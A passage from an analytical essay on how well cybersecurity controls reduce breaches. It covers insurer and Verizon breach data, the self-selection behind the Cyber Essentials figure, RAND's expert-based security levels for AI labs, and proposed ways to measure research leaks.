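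The 2025 follow-up looked more closely at how well companies use their controls. It covered thousands of organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). In Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), phishing-resistant MFA was associated with a 9 per cent lower chance of a breach than other MFA. Each additional quarter of a company's computers running detection software was associated with a 10 per cent lower chance of a breach. If these reductions multiply, a company that extended the software from a quarter of its computers to all of them would have a 27 per cent lower chance (1 − 0.9^3).

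Companies that rehearsed their response to a breach were 13 per cent less likely to have a serious incident. A rehearsal can't keep an intruder out, but it could help staff stop an intrusion before it became serious enough to count, or it could be something that careful companies do. There seems to be some confusion about where response planning ranks among the controls. Marsh McLennan put it fifth, Musselwhite's *Cyber incident response planning a key control in reducing cyber risk* (2025) put it fourth, and Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) put it first. The exact rank matters little because the ratios only loosely separate one control from the next.

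Insurers lose money when they misjudge a customer, so they have a strong reason to know which controls work. Yet Pain and Romanosky (2026) report in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* that most insurers still struggle to assess cyber risk accurately, partly because they see little of their customers' internal systems. Claims data also leave out most of the harm that concerns a lab, because cyber policies mainly cover repairs, lost business and legal costs. A company whose training recipe has leaked may incur none of these.

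### A certificate and 92 per cent fewer claims

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014, certifies organisations that have five basic technical controls, such as installing updates promptly and limiting who can use which account. Officials often say that certified organisations make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. In 2024 a minister said that "we can now prove" the scheme works, according to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, and the government also presented the figure as proof in a later press release.

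Anne W's blog post for the National Cyber Security Centre, *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, traces the figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. An earlier official figure was 80 per cent. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) says this one compared certified organisations with others that had the same policy but no certificate. That is a fairer comparison than one between different policies, but the organisations still chose whether to get certified.

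Self-selection can produce numbers like these without any help from the certificate. Suppose careful companies have a 1 per cent chance of making a claim in a year and careless ones a 10 per cent chance. Suppose also that 95 per cent of certified companies are careful, compared with 30 per cent of the rest, and that certification changes nothing. Then the claim rates are

- certified: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 per cent
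- uncertified: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 10 = 7.3 per cent.

Certified companies could make 80 per cent fewer claims than uncertified ones even if certification did nothing to reduce their risk. If it instead cut their risk by 60 per cent, their claim rate would be 0.58 per cent, 92 per cent below that of uncertified companies. A 92 per cent difference is therefore compatible with a useful scheme, but nobody could work out the size of the benefit from that figure.

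Certified companies do seem unusual. The Record reported that just over 31,000 organisations had a certificate at the end of February 2024, out of more than five million that could have applied. Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 current and former users of the scheme and 516 organisations that had never joined. Users rated their worry about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for the others. They also thought they would very probably have introduced the controls anyway, though some may have overrated their own diligence. The evaluation notes that users may be "more predisposed to being cyber secure".

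A 2015 technical test cited in the evaluation provides better evidence for the controls. The five controls mitigated 99 per cent of the internet-based vulnerabilities tested, and none were mitigated without them. This shows that the controls block common attacks, which is the scheme's purpose. The result is not evidence that they would stop an employee from copying files or a state from exploiting an undisclosed vulnerability.

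To test whether certification reduces insurance claims, the government could offer it free to a random half of the companies that ask for it and compare the two groups' claims a year later.

### How intruders get in

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* draws on nearly a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate intrusions. It covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries, most of them from the year ending in autumn 2025. Verizon counts a case as a breach only if somebody has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party.

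| Category | Share of breaches | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 31% | The intruder first got in through a software flaw |
| Phishing | 16% | The intruder tricked someone with a fake message |
| Credential abuse | 13% | The intruder first got in with somebody's login |
| Third party | 48% | A supplier's service or software played a part |
| Human element | 62% | Someone fell for a trick, made a mistake or lost control of a login |
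| Privilege misuse | 3% | Someone misused access that he or she legitimately had |

The categories overlap. If Hacktron had been a criminal group, its break-in through OpenAI's forum would have counted under both the first and the fourth. The shares for first entry cover only outsiders, because they exclude breaches caused by mistakes and by misuse of access.

Software flaws have overtaken stolen logins for the first time in the 19-year history of Verizon's report, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to use, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, and the median time to fix one rose from 32 to 43 days. The third-party share has risen faster. It was 15 per cent two editions ago and 30 per cent in the previous edition, according to Security Management's *Verizon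 2025 DBIR* (2025).

The 62 per cent includes breaches in which an outsider did the harm, though people often misread it as the share caused by insiders. In the 2025 edition, the largest component of the human element was abuse of credentials, followed by manipulation of staff, as a chart reproduced by DomainTools shows, and outsiders did the harm in most of those cases. According to Verizon, the share of breaches for which someone inside the organisation was responsible ranges from 5 per cent in manufacturing to 22 per cent in education, but this includes honest mistakes, such as leaving documents on a plane. The 3 per cent for privilege misuse comes closest to measuring the insider threat that worries a lab.

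That figure was 7 per cent a year earlier. The number of cases fell much less steeply than the share, from about 850 (7 per cent of 12,195 breaches) to about 660 (3 per cent of more than 22,000).

Each cause's share of breaches can mislead about controls in the same way. Suppose 100 companies suffer breaches, 30 through stolen logins, 30 through software flaws and 40 by other routes. If security keys had prevented 20 of the login breaches, software flaws would account for 30 of the remaining 80, or 38 per cent, even though the number of breaches they caused had not changed. A lab that responded to the higher share by cutting its budget for keys would be cutting back a control that worked.

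Detection matters even more for research theft. In 48 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's data, the attackers used ransomware to lock the victim's files and then demanded money, so the victim was almost certain to notice. Suppose there were 100 ransomware attacks and 100 silent thefts of documents, and the victims noticed 95 of the attacks and 5 of the thefts. Silent theft would make up half of all cases but only 5 per cent of recorded cases.

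The records are therefore best for showing which routes attackers use. A lab can safely conclude from them that it should patch quickly and watch its suppliers, but not that insiders account for only 3 per cent of its risk.

In the report, data loss prevention (DLP) software flagged 858,440 attempts by employees to send material to AI tools their companies had not approved. Source code was the most common type, and 3.2 per cent of the violations, or about 27,000, involved research and technical documents. Most of the violations came from careless employees at ordinary companies, and nobody knows how many of the documents mattered. Still, the figures suggest that an approved assistant may prevent more leaks than security teams recognise, because it gives staff less reason to use an outside one.

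### How RAND turned opinions into levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had no count of stolen insights, so they asked specialists. Two weeks before a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, they sent out worksheets listing attack vectors and security measures. Ten participants attended in person and ten remotely. Eight of the specialists also gave 45-minute interviews.

The specialists gave yes-or-no answers on whether each attack was feasible and whether defences could reduce it. The researchers pooled the answers, converted them to a scale from 1 to 5, and calculated "gap scores" by comparing how capable the attackers seemed with how strong the defences seemed. For example, if bribing an employee scored 4 for an OC3 attacker and the draft defences at ISL3 scored 2, the gap would suggest that ISL3 needed more measures. If the scores were reversed, ISL3 might be stricter than necessary.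 The researchers used the gap scores to help finalise the levels, along with later comments from participants and from people at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Yes-or-no answers lose a good deal of information, because the final score reflects how many specialists think an attack is feasible more than how feasible it is. Suppose 20 specialists each say "yes" to any attack they think has more than a 50 per cent chance of success. If all 20 put the chance at 60 per cent for one attack, it gets the top score. If ten put the chance at 95 per cent for a second attack and the other ten at 40 per cent, only half say "yes", so it scores lower, although the average estimate is 67.5 per cent.

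The panel of 20 was also small, and its members were not a random sample. If 70 per cent of all suitable specialists would say "yes" to a question, the share saying "yes" in even a random panel of 20 could easily be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent.

A larger panel would still not measure a control's effect. Specialists rarely find out when a control has failed or worked unnoticed. They also read the same reports and hear about the same famous cases, so their opinions are not independent, and twenty people can share one mistake. Insurers may have shared one too. Before 2023 most of them named detection software, MFA and control of administrator rights as the top three controls, but hardening then ranked first in Marsh McLennan's claims data. At least one of these rankings must be wrong, and it may be the one based on claims, for the reasons above.

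The specialists' views and the breach records also differ on how much of the threat comes through staff. Participants in RAND's workshop consistently named human intelligence, such as bribery and casual questioning, as the highest-priority threat, while privilege misuse makes up 3 per cent of Verizon's breaches. Both could be right. Verizon's cases come from all kinds of organisations, and most of the attackers wanted money. The specialists had in mind rivals and states that want a secret, and a case in which a bribed researcher photographs a screen would probably never enter Verizon's data. For a lab, the specialists' view seems the better guide, because they were at least considering attackers who want its secrets.

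ISL3 alone adds 37 measures, from clean desks to codewords, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't rank them because each organisation has a different starting point. This is reasonable, but a lab that can implement only ten of them this year has to use its own judgement to choose which ones.

### The missing number

None of these sources measures how much research leaks from AI labs, or how much any control reduces those leaks. A handful of cases are public, most of them revealed by a prosecution, a journalist or a researcher who wanted credit. Labs publish how many security flaws they have fixed, but they disclose almost nothing about the research that has leaked.

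Full disclosure would be of limited help because there are so few labs. If a control halved a lab's yearly chance of a serious leak from 20 to 10 per cent, a statistician would need about 400 lab-years of data (one lab observed for one year is one lab-year), half from labs with the control and half from labs without it, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Five labs would take 80 years to produce that much data.

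A usable dataset would therefore have to compare smaller things than companies. A lab has thousands of channels, documents and repositories, and it could keep a record for each:

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| How many people and programs can read the item | Turning a count of leaks into a rate |
| Which controls covered it, and from what date they worked | Telling a control that failed from one that had not arrived |
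| What leaked, in what form, and how many months of lead it was worth | Keeping a training recipe from counting the same as a lunch menu |
| Who took it and by what route | Comparison with other industries |
| When the leak began, when the lab noticed, and how | Showing how long leaks stay hidden |
| Tests and searches that found nothing | Counting successes as well as failures |

For the fourth row, labs could use VERIS, the open scheme in which Verizon records attackers and their methods.

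Silent leaks would still be missing, but a lab can estimate them by staging some. Suppose trusted employees secretly copy decoy documents on 40 occasions and the security team notices ten. If the team also caught three real leaks that year, the true number may be around

3 ÷ (10 ÷ 40) = 12.

An estimate from three cases is very rough, and real thieves may hide better than colleagues pretending to be thieves. The estimate would still be more informative than reporting only the three cases.

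A lab could also run its own trials. If it wants channel memberships to lapse after three months, it can start with a random half of its teams. Six months later, testers log in with ordinary accounts from both groups and count how many sensitive documents they can open. This measures exposure instead of theft, but it produces results in months.

Pooling the records between labs would be harder. With only five or so contributors, removing the labs' names would do little to hide their identities. If a record described an intruder getting in through a public forum, anyone who follows the news could identify the lab. A lab might also fear that its records would be used in a lawsuit. Pain and Romanosky describe the same reluctance among insurance customers, who withhold details of an attack for fear of revealing commercially valuable information or creating legal trouble. A neutral body could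 hold the records and publish only totals. A lab that doesn't trust such a body can still learn a good deal by comparing its own teams.
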